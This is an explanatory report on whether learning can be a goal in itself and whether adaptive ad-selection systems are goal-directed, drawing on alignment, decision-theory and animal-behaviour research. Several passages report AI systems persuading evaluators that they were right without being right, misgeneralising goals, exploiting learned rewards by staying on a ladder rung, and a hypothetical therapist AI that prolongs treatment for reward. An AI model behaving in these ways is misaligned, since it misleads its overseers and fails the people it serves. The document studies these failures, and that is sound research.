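# Can learning be a goal in itself, and are adaptive narrow systems goal-directed?

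## What do "goal", "learning" and "adaptive" mean here?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial systems pursue the aims people intend for them. It raises two linked questions about learning. The first is whether a system can aim at learning, or at the ability to learn, for its own sake, or only as a means to some other aim. The second is whether systems that do one limited job and keep adjusting to feedback, such as the software that picks advertisements for web pages, are already goal-directed. Goal-directed here means producing behaviour because of the outcomes it brings about. People easily misunderstand each other on both questions because they use "goal" for several different things and "learning" for almost any change in a machine.

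A small example helps keep the meanings apart. A web page has room for one ad, and a program chooses between an ad for a florist and an ad for a running-shoe shop. The program has a few facts about each visit, such as the search words and the time of day. It shows an ad, records whether the visitor clicks, and uses that record when the next visitor arrives. Real ad systems also involve auctions, bids and many more ads, but defining the terms doesn't require them.

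### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of final goals and making plastic as an example of an instrumental goal, since people make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it.

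The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses survival as an example. Humans often seem to value their own survival for itself. An artificial agent might not, but could still try to survive because doing so helps it achieve its other goals. The two usually behave alike, but they differ when survival stops being useful. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee would let a truck flatten it if that somehow got the coffee delivered, while a human would be more reluctant.

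Learning raises the same difficulty. If the ad program sometimes shows the florist's ad to someone who is more likely to click on the shoe ad, an observer might call that curiosity, but the program might equally be trying out the florist's ad to get more clicks later.

### Three things that people call a system's goal

The "goal" of the ad program can mean three different things. It can mean the designer's purpose, which for the site's owner is sales. It can mean the training objective, which is clicks, because the learning procedure scores the program by clicks and adjusts it to raise that score. Or it can mean what the trained system's behaviour aims at, which someone who has only watched the program would identify as whatever its choices regularly bring about. That may be clicks, or something that has so far coincided with clicks. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have drawn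 nearly the same distinctions, which Analytics India Magazine reports as an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour).

The program can meet its training objective without serving its purpose when clicks are a poor stand-in for sales. Suppose the shoe ad has a tiny "close" button, and visitors click the ad by accident while trying to close it. The program's score rises, but nobody buys shoes. Alignment researchers call this goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with the same pattern, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes narrowing the gap by representing the designer's intention as a collection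 of specific requirements instead of a single objective, and then asking whether success on those requirements extends to ones the system has never encountered. For the ad program, the requirements might include "the visitor stays on the shop's page" as well as "the visitor clicks". The paper acknowledges that choosing requirements that capture the intention faithfully is still an open problem.

The behaviour can also depart from the objective when the objective is exactly right. Suppose the site's owner does want clicks, and throughout training the florist's ad happened to have a red banner and draw most of them. Training could then have produced a program that favours the florist or one that favours red banners, and the click record fits both. The two programs would behave differently if the shops swapped colours. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger,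 van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical maze agent with the same ambiguity. The agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so it may later head for blue doors or for red things that are not doors.

Something like this has happened. Researchers trained an agent in a game where the coin always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent had learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". This is called goal misgeneralisation, a term that *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves for systems that stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. An ad program that picks at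 random once the banners change has instead broken down. The difference matters for repairs. Making a system more capable usually fixes a breakdown, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system that plans towards a wrong goal may do more damage as its planning improves.

Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training ends, a system's output no longer depends on the training objective. The maze and coin agents had finished training, but the ad program keeps learning. If red banners stop drawing clicks, its click estimates for them fall and its preference for red fades. A system that keeps learning therefore follows its training objective more closely than a frozen one does, although with a delay and only where it still receives feedback.

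People disagree about what it takes for a system to "aim at" something. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into systems that give no ground for it, as people do when they complain that their car didn't want to start in the morning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which a human designed to keep water in the bottle but which doesn't itself search for ways of doing so. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Their looser notion, the "behavioural objective", is roughly the objective that an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour alone. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one. The ad program falls somewhere in between. It holds scores for its options and picks the higher one, but it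 has only two options, so its "search" is a single comparison. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have stricter and looser tests for such cases.

A system's training objective may not be its own aim, so it can't resolve this dispute. Textbooks on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards which actions to take) encourage treating the two as the same by describing reward as the learner's goal. But rewards reinforce behavior, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the reasons behind that behavior are largely unknown. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* sets a demanding standard for a "reward optimizer": it must reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For instance, it would rather collect the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the reward. An ad program that met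 this standard would prefer a false entry in the click log to a real click that went unrecorded. The essay argues that training does not generally produce such systems, but its argument covers only one family of methods, those that directly reinforce rewarded actions without building a model of the world. It therefore doesn't settle the matter for systems that plan.

### Learning, and feedback without learning

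Learning, as both questions use the word, is a lasting change in how a system responds, caused by experience or feedback. A thermostat uses feedback without learning. It compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off, but its rule stays the same, so with the dial at 20 degrees it always turns the heating on at 17. The ad program learns, because the clicks it records between Monday and Friday can change which ad it shows to the same kind of visitor using the same search words.

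Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew a similar line in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He distinguished the simple feedback of control engineering, where the results of past performance serve only as numerical data for correcting a system, from a process where they can "change the general method and pattern of performance", which he thought may well be called learning. He imagined an anti-aircraft gun that gathered statistics on how planes fly and built its own aiming rule from them, though as far as he knew nobody had made one. He knew of a telephone system at the Philips company in Holland that recorded past calls and reapportioned its service to match. The telephone system is an adaptive narrow system as this report uses the term, because it keeps adjusting to feedback within a single limited task.

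The blog post *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010) describes the distinction as strange, starting with Wiener's treatment of "numerical data" as a simple special case. The objection has some force for modern software, where the method is itself a set of numbers. The ad program's estimated click rates change, but its rule, "show the ad with the higher estimate", stays the same, so one can argue either that its method changes or that only its data does. The definition by responses avoids this problem because it requires only that the same input come to produce a lastingly different output. The program learns by that definition, which is fairly easy to meet because it doesn't require understanding, let alone a wish to learn.

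Wiener relays an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that is relevant to how much purpose we should attribute to such machines. A machine with a haphazard structure passes through many states. The states near equilibrium last and the others vanish, so what remains looks purposeful although nobody built a purpose in. Wiener first describes this as an *appearance* of purposefulness, but a few lines later he describes a mechanism that "seeks for its own purpose" through learning. The dispute over adaptive systems is largely about which of these two claims is right.

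### Three kinds of machine learning

In supervised learning, every example comes with the correct answer. The ad program might learn from old records. For each past visit, it takes in the facts about the visit and the ad on the page, predicts the chance of a click, compares that with what the visitor did, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Its predictions don't change the correct answers, and as long as the records are fixed, they don't affect later examples either.

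Choosing ads is harder, because, as the blog post *Contextual Bandits* explains, a click on one ad does not generally reveal whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The standard model for this situation is the contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each round has three steps:

1. Some information about the situation arrives (the context).
2. The program picks one of the available ads.
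3. It observes the reward for that ad alone, say 1 for a click and 0 for none.

In the simplest version, which ignores context, the program keeps a running average for each ad and corrects it after every showing:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (result − old estimate)

where n is the number of times that the ad has now appeared. If the shoe ad has drawn 3 clicks in 100 showings, its estimate is 0.03. A click on the next showing lifts it to about 0.0396, and no click lowers it to about 0.0297. The florist's estimate stays put, because the program has found out nothing about the florist. A program that always showed the ad with the higher estimate could therefore drop a good ad for ever after a run of bad luck, so designers make it try the other one from time to time, perhaps by picking at random on one visit in ten.

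Context makes the program far more useful ("if the search contains *flowers*, show the florist") but the learning harder. Keeping separate averages for every context would require data in proportion to the number of contexts. Better methods compare whole rules for matching ads to contexts. Theorists measure these methods by regret, which is how much less reward the learner earns than the best rule in a given set would have earned. For EXP4, which *Contextual Bandits* describes as the first algorithm for the problem, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T × ln H), where H is the number of rules. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth.

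The contextual bandit model normally assumes that the program's choices do not affect which contexts arrive later. Real visitors may not fit this assumption, since they can get tired of an ad or stop coming. The learner does not account for such effects. Researchers call it myopic, meaning that its training uses only the immediate result of each output.

In full reinforcement learning, unlike in the bandit case, an action affects the next situation as well as the immediate reward, and the learner tries to maximise total reward over time. Suppose the shoe ad draws a click on 5 per cent of showings but each showing drives one visitor in ten away for good, while the florist's ad draws a click on 4 per cent and drives nobody away. A bandit learner settles on the shoe ad because it gets more clicks per showing. But a visitor who would otherwise come a hundred times comes only about ten times if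 she is shown the shoe ad, and produces half a click on average. If she is shown the florist's ad, she produces four. A reinforcement learner that counted all hundred visits, and had enough experience of returning visitors, would settle on the florist's ad.

### Three readings of "learning is the goal"

Each sense of "goal" gives the phrase "learning is the goal" a different meaning. On the first reading, it means that designers want a system that can learn. The owner of the ad program surely does, because tastes change and a fixed rule would become outdated. This is a claim about what people want, and it can be true even if the program is scored only on clicks.

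On the second reading, the training objective rewards learning. An engineer could score the program by learning progress, meaning how much its prediction error falls over a period of experience, instead of by clicks. The program would then do best by showing ads whose click rates it was getting better at predicting, whether or not anybody clicked. Or the engineer could train it on many ad campaigns and score how quickly it masters a new one, which is meta-learning. In both cases, one can read the code to check whether the scoring formula rewards learning.

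The third reading is that the trained system itself seeks to learn. The code for the training objective doesn't show whether it does. Hubinger and colleagues offer a loose analogy with evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly do not care how common their genes become. Similarly, a system rewarded for learning might end up pursuing something else, and a system rewarded for clicks might end up seeking information. Even a system that seeks information may not seek it for its own sake.

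*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* remarks that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. One could therefore try to find out whether a system has learning as a goal in itself by looking at what it does when new information can no longer help it. But the result would need careful interpretation. If the ad program's designer has fixed the rule "pick at random on one visit in ten", the program will still try the weaker ad on the last day of the campaign, when nothing it learns can be useful. That line of code will make it do so whether or not it has any goal.

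## Why would a system with another goal need to learn?

Trying the weaker ad can't help the ad program on the last day of a campaign. A month earlier, the same trial might have gained many times what it lost, because the program could have used the result in thousands of later showings. The argument that learning is only ever a means is based on this difference. A system learns in order to choose better, so it has no reason to keep learning once it has no choices left to make.

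### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good gave a mathematical answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle using Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse can work out one probability that the horse wins, and someone who also knows many other relevant facts will get a different one. Ayer was criticising a theory that treats probability as a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. Good answered that, by the bettor's own reckoning, choosing after gathering more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high as choosing without it.

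Good considered a person who must choose one of several acts and can first make an observation that costs nothing. He assumed that this person always picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the person updates by conditionalisation: after learning E, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability given E. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the acts, E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results of the observation, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of an act given a result. The theorem is then:

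Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side is the expected utility of observing first and then choosing. The right side is the expected utility of choosing now.

To prove this, let A* be the act that the person would choose now. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Whatever the result, A* is still available, so the best act at that point is at least as good as A*. This holds on average too, so observing before choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing A* now. The gain is strictly positive if some result that might occur would make another act better than A*, and zero if A* would remain a best choice after every result.

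Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare making an observation to setting taxes state by state. A government could apply one tax regime to the whole United States, or it could apply in each state the regime that gives that state's residents the highest total income. The second approach does at least as well as any uniform regime in every state, so it does at least as well overall. An observation similarly lets a person choose a different act for each result instead of one act for all of them.

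Others saw this before Good. Torsell lists a two-page note by Frank Ramsey, which Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986; a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book; and a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued from repeated bets.

### What a fact is worth to the ad program

Suppose the ad program has 10,000 showings left and two ads. Ad A gets clicks on 5 per cent of showings. Ad B is new, and its click rate is either 2 per cent or 10 per cent, with equal probability. The program could commit to one ad now, or it could first learn B's true rate without using any showings.

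| | Clicks if B's rate is 2% | Clicks if B's rate is 10% | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A throughout | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Show B throughout | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Learn B's rate, then choose | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |

Without the information, the best choice is B, with 600 expected clicks. With the information, the expected number rises to 750. The difference of 150 clicks is the value of information, meaning the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. This value shrinks as the campaign runs down, to 15 clicks with 1,000 showings left and zero with none left.

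Uncertainty alone doesn't make information valuable. If B's rate were either 6 or 14 per cent, it would be just as uncertain, but B would beat A either way, so finding out the rate would not change the choice. Information that cannot change any later choice or its payoff is non-instrumental, and a system whose only goal is clicks has no reason to collect it.

A real program has to use showings to get such information. In the first example this loses no clicks, since B is already the better bet and showing it also tests it. Suppose instead that B's rate is either 2 or 7 per cent, an average of 4.5. A program that always showed the ad with the higher estimate would show A for the whole campaign, collect 500 clicks, and never learn B's rate. Trying B for 500 showings would lose 2.5 clicks on average, but it would nearly always reveal the true rate, because B would get about 10 clicks in one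 case and about 35 in the other. The program could then use the better ad for the remaining 9,500 showings and finish with about 592 expected clicks. If only 500 showings remained, the same trial would still lose 2.5 clicks on average and leave no showings in which to recover them. A program that explored only to get more clicks would therefore test early and stop before the end, unlike the one with the fixed rule "pick at random on one visit in ten".

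### Where the theorem fails

Good's theorem covers only free evidence, meaning evidence that takes no money, time or effort to obtain. Ahmed and Salow point out that it gives nobody a reason to have every accountant check a tax return, or to read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it. Bostrom adds that storing and processing knowledge also takes resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may likewise have little need for knowledge of its own.

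A second difficulty is that Good's theorem assumes a person who handles every result perfectly, and a system with limited computation may not. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos in which the theorem fails for people who take signals at face value, forget things or engage in wishful thinking. An ad program that abandoned B after ten showings without a click would make this kind of mistake, because at a true click rate of 7 per cent, ten showings bring no click nearly half the time.

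Evidence can also harm you when other people respond to your having it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, describes a choice between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, you can look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and can expect $1. If you do look, you conclude that she probably foresaw it and take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average beforehand. Looking therefore costs you 50 cents in expectation, although the weather doesn't affect the payoff. Schwarz's calculation uses causal decision theory, which counts only what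 an act brings about. Another of his examples involves nobody else. A plot summary that names the villain ruins a crime novel, so a reader who would enjoy the suspense does better to choose a book without such a summary.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample concerns inexact observation. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance only narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. You can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Without looking, you would sensibly decline both. If you look when the hand is at 53, your evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" seems two-thirds likely and you buy the losing bet. At every even position you likewise buy the losing bet on "odd", so you know in advance that looking will lose you 60 cents. An obvious objection is that you could tell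 what your evidence was and work out the exact position from it. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude should not depend on it. The puzzle is a real one for the theory of evidence, but it hardly applies to the ad program, which can read exactly what its click log contains.

These exceptions limit how much a rational system will want to know, and in several of them it does better by staying ignorant. They give it no new reason to want knowledge for itself. Good proved that a system can have a reason to learn without valuing knowledge for its own sake, but his theorem can't show that learning is only a means, because, as Bostrom notes, formal models of the value of information assume that knowledge has no final value. A system that did value knowledge for its own sake would count it among its outcomes, and might give something up to learn B's rate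 even after the last showing.

### Learning as a means to almost any goal

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that the same reasoning applies to most goals other than clicks. Omohundro (2008) starts from a system that looks ahead and takes the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals. Some of those actions would change its own software or hardware. Many such changes would do harm, but a good one lasts and improves everything the system does afterwards. The system therefore has a strong reason to look for good changes, and if it lacks an accurate model of itself, it has a reason to build one through learning and study. In the text of a ten-minute talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture in this way.

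Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some objectives help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better cognition is one of his examples, and he expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi could still want to know a lot about computer engineering.

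Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge like hunger. He observes that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. On his account, an AI could likewise have a reason to learn without having a drive to do so. He also warns against assuming that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would share the scientific curiosity that people associate with great minds.

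The argument is conceptual, and it applies to systems that can recognise what would help them later. The ad program has no model of itself and doesn't consider how to improve. It explores by following a rule an engineer wrote, so the engineer did the reasoning about means and ends. Even for more capable systems, the thesis has critics. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines it from four directions, one of which is "the messy case of human motivations". People, the most familiar intelligent agents, don't neatly separate their means from their ends.

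### Exploring without curiosity

People usually investigate things because they are curious and enjoy it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine with good reasons to investigate would not need anything similar. It could estimate how useful new information is likely to be and act on the estimate. They accept that curiosity probably evolved because knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee, but they reject the inference that an intelligent AI must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything.

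The difficult cases for Yudkowsky and Soares are those where the value of investigating seems impossible to estimate. Someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there for no particular reason, and finds treasure. They reply that people's hunches about what to investigate already reflect what has proved useful in the past. Almost anybody would be curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about waking to find their hand still attached to their wrist. A mind without curiosity could study past cases and form the general concept of information that proves valuable for non-obvious reasons. It might then decide to always check the squawk and to check the ground only when that takes little effort, and revise this policy as results came in.

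They also ask whether such a mind would choose to add curiosity to itself because curiosity is pleasant. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that a version of itself that pursued happiness would be glad of the change. But it would also predict that this version would spend resources on being happy and make fewer cubes, which is a reason to decline by its present standard. They compare this to offering humans a drug that makes them love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for getting into the car, but someone who came to love it might keep opening and closing the door and never drive anywhere.

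This is a good argument that a capable mind without curiosity would not acquire it by reflection. A developer who wanted a curious AI, as one proposal for making AI safe recommends, would have to build the curiosity in. The argument is weaker against the possibility that training produces curiosity unintentionally. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that large language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information. They suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if the AI regards the drive as a tool. But if it values discovery for its own sake, removing the drive would be a loss by its own standard, and it could refuse for the same reason the cube-maker refuses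 happiness.

### How a means gets into the reward

A means can enter a system at the level of its reward, and there are circumstances in which a designer would want it to. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that reinforcement learning usually runs together. One is fitness, the measure by which evolution or a designer judges an agent's whole life. The other is the reward signal from which the agent learns while it lives. They defined the optimal reward for a given agent as follows:

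r* = the reward function r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some range, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The definition doesn't require r* to equal fitness, and in the experiments the two differed.

In one of these experiments, a simulated agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. The agent could move, open a box or eat. Once food was available, a closed box always held some. An opened box stayed half-open for one time step, and then the food was lost, so the agent had to eat on the step right after opening it. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and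 the state of the two boxes. They gave each agent a standard learning method and judged each reward function by how much the agents ate.

The most telling version lasted 20,000 steps and had no food for the first 10,000, so no behaviour could raise fitness above zero during that time. The best reward function gave 0.5 for being fed with both boxes open and 0.3 for being fed with one open. A hungry agent received −0.01 while one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the foodless half of their lives and began eating at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating could not start learning that boxes mattered until step 10,000, and they collected less food over their lives.

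The search kept only rewards that led to more eating, so it selected for opening boxes as a means to food. But the agent had never eaten anything when it learned to open them, so it cannot have learned to do so because opening had led to food. It opened boxes because its reward favoured opening them. This is the clearest answer to the claim that learning and exploring must remain means. A reward can be selected only for its results and still produce a learner that explores for the reward rather than for those results. The experiment doesn't show that learning can be a final goal, since the agent was rewarded for particular states of the boxes, not for new knowledge or better prediction. A reward also doesn't settle what the trained system aims at.

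An agent's limits help to explain why a separate reward for practice can be useful. An agent that knew food was coming, and could plan 10,000 steps ahead, would practise on the boxes for the sake of the later meals and need no reward for practising. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, when an agent's abilities are limited, a well-designed internal reward that differs from the designer's own goal can help it perform better. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing a mind that can estimate the value of information well enough not to need such a reward. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because the two groups are discussing systems of different ability. Existing systems learn with limited data, memory and foresight, so the results about limited agents are more relevant to them.

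The following year, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Jonathan Sorg found in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that there is no hard and fast computational difference between ordinary rewards and intrinsic rewards, which were inspired by animal curiosity. Some rewarded behaviours, such as eating, contribute directly to evolutionary success, while others contribute less directly, with every degree in between.

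### When rewarding a means goes wrong

A second experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto showed how easily such a reward can fail to promote fitness. The agent gained fitness only by eating but could not eat while thirsty. The best reward functions penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of just 0.04. Some reward functions gave so much reward for not being thirsty that the agents drank plenty but ate too rarely.

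Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that in some environments even a slight mistake of this sort is disastrous. Their central example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It can try to move from there to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, it can stay indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large amount M. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

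Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. An agent that keeps moving needs about 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Suppose the designer, knowing that the instrumental goal leads to something good, mistakenly assigns it a reward of 5. Under this proxy reward, an agent that keeps moving earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

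Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. They distinguish a state's reward, which it yields immediately, from its value, which also counts the rewards that can be expected to follow. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. However small the fixed degree of conflation β, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent that maximises the proxy settle at the instrumental goal.

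Proxies of this kind can arise even when the designer is careful. A common way to teach a system what people want is to ask them which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. The learning procedure treats their answers as reflecting only the rewards inside each clip. But people also consider where a clip ends, and will prefer one that finishes at the foot of a useful staircase. Under a simple model of such choices, Marklund and colleagues prove that comparing single steps this way yields a proxy that matches value except for a constant.

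Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from an actual system is an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key. Its reward, learned from human preferences, was high when it climbed, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with compulsive habits such as constant handwashing. Treatment begins by asking a patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then gradually longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, it might get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The theorem covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more general where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and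 useful but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit, but they leave a proof to future work.

Learning is a useful but often unrewarding activity of this sort, and a bonus for it can fail in a similar way. Suppose an engineer worries that the ad program explores too little, and adds a bonus of 0.05 clicks each time it shows an ad with little data behind it. The program's best established ad draws 5 clicks per 100 showings, while new ads average 2. With the bonus, new ads score an average of 7 per 100 showings, and the established ad still scores 5. If advertisers keep supplying new ads, the program can go on testing them without ever settling on a good one, and its clicks fall by more than half. An engineer who compared bonuses by the clicks they eventually produced, much as Singh, Lewis and Barto compared rewards by fitness, would reject this one.

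## Can learning be wanted for its own sake?

A designer can reward exploration, as the engineer did with the bonus for new ads, but that doesn't show that anyone or anything wants to learn for its own sake. One test is to offer a person, an animal or a machine non-instrumental information, which it can't use to get anything else it wants, and see whether it gives up something to get it. Suppose a lottery has already been drawn, the winners will get their money on Friday, and nobody can spend it or make plans with it before then. Someone who pays a pound to hear the result on Monday is buying non-instrumental information. By Good's reasoning, a person who cared only about money would pay nothing for it.

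Giving up rewards isn't conclusive evidence that a system wants to learn. The ad program with the fixed rule for random picks would go on giving up clicks even if it already had both exact click rates. A creature that wants to learn should stop giving up rewards when there is nothing to find out. If a different option becomes the one that provides information, the creature should switch to that option.

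### Animals and people that pay for useless news

The psychologist Harry Harlow reported an early case in 1950. He gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held together by fastenings such as pins and hooks. They took it apart repeatedly and got better at it without being given food. Theories that explained all learning by hunger, thirst and similar needs had trouble explaining this. But the monkeys gave up only effort, and they may have enjoyed handling the parts whether or not they learned anything.

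*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) describes an experiment in which the animals had nothing to handle. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A few seconds later they received a drink of water, which was equally likely to be big or small whichever target they chose. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the size of the drink in advance, and the other led to a symbol that gave no information about the size. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

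The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare, for example by tensing their cheeks to make the water more pleasant to drink. To test this, the researchers added a second symbol that always revealed how much water was coming, well before it arrived. The monkeys could now choose only whether to find out at once or a little later, and they still preferred to find out at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one. The researchers also recorded from 47 brain cells that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Cells that signalled the expected amount of water also signalled that information was coming, and they did so more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference.

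Getting the news required no sacrifice in that experiment. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to get such news. According to the University of Rochester, where two of the researchers worked, the monkeys picked the gamble with early news even when its possible winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which starlings gave up far more. They preferred an option that gave food on 5 per cent of trials to one that gave food on 50 per cent, losing nine-tenths of the food they could have had. The poorer option's only advantage was that it signalled the outcome during a ten-second wait.

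People pay for such news as well, though often not much. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), people played a lottery in which each round paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. While they waited for the result, five cards turned over one by one from whichever of two sets they had chosen. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss, while the colours in the other set were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which players paid only if they won. The 40 people in the first experiment gave up 2.87 per cent of their available winnings on average, and they chose the informative cards less often as the price rose.

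*When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) offered people information in exchange for pain instead of money. Forty volunteers could accept a hot stimulus on the forearm to learn how much a coin flip had won them. The researchers told them that the winnings would count either way. The volunteers accepted even the strongest stimulus, which averaged about 46°C and which they had rated as high pain, nearly half the times it was offered.

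### Knowledge, good news or relief?

People might make these payments for the pleasure of anticipation rather than for knowledge. Hearing good news early gives them longer to enjoy the prospect, which economists call savouring.

Savouring can't explain the preference by itself. Suppose a prize is worth 1 and the chance of winning it is one half. A person who hears the result early looks forward to a full prize half of the time and to nothing otherwise, which averages 0.5. A person who stays in the dark looks forward to half a prize every time, which is also 0.5. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that surprise makes the anticipation stronger:

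weight of anticipation = baseline + c × |surprise|

Surprise here is the difference between what the person expected and what the news implies, and c sets how much it matters. Unexpected good news now brings extra pleasure, while bad news leaves nothing to look forward to, so the average for the informed person rises above 0.5. The model reproduces the monkeys' choices without giving information any value of its own. It also explains why pigeons choose a signalled 50 per cent chance of food over certain food only when the wait is long enough. A longer wait leaves more time for savouring but does not change the amount of information.

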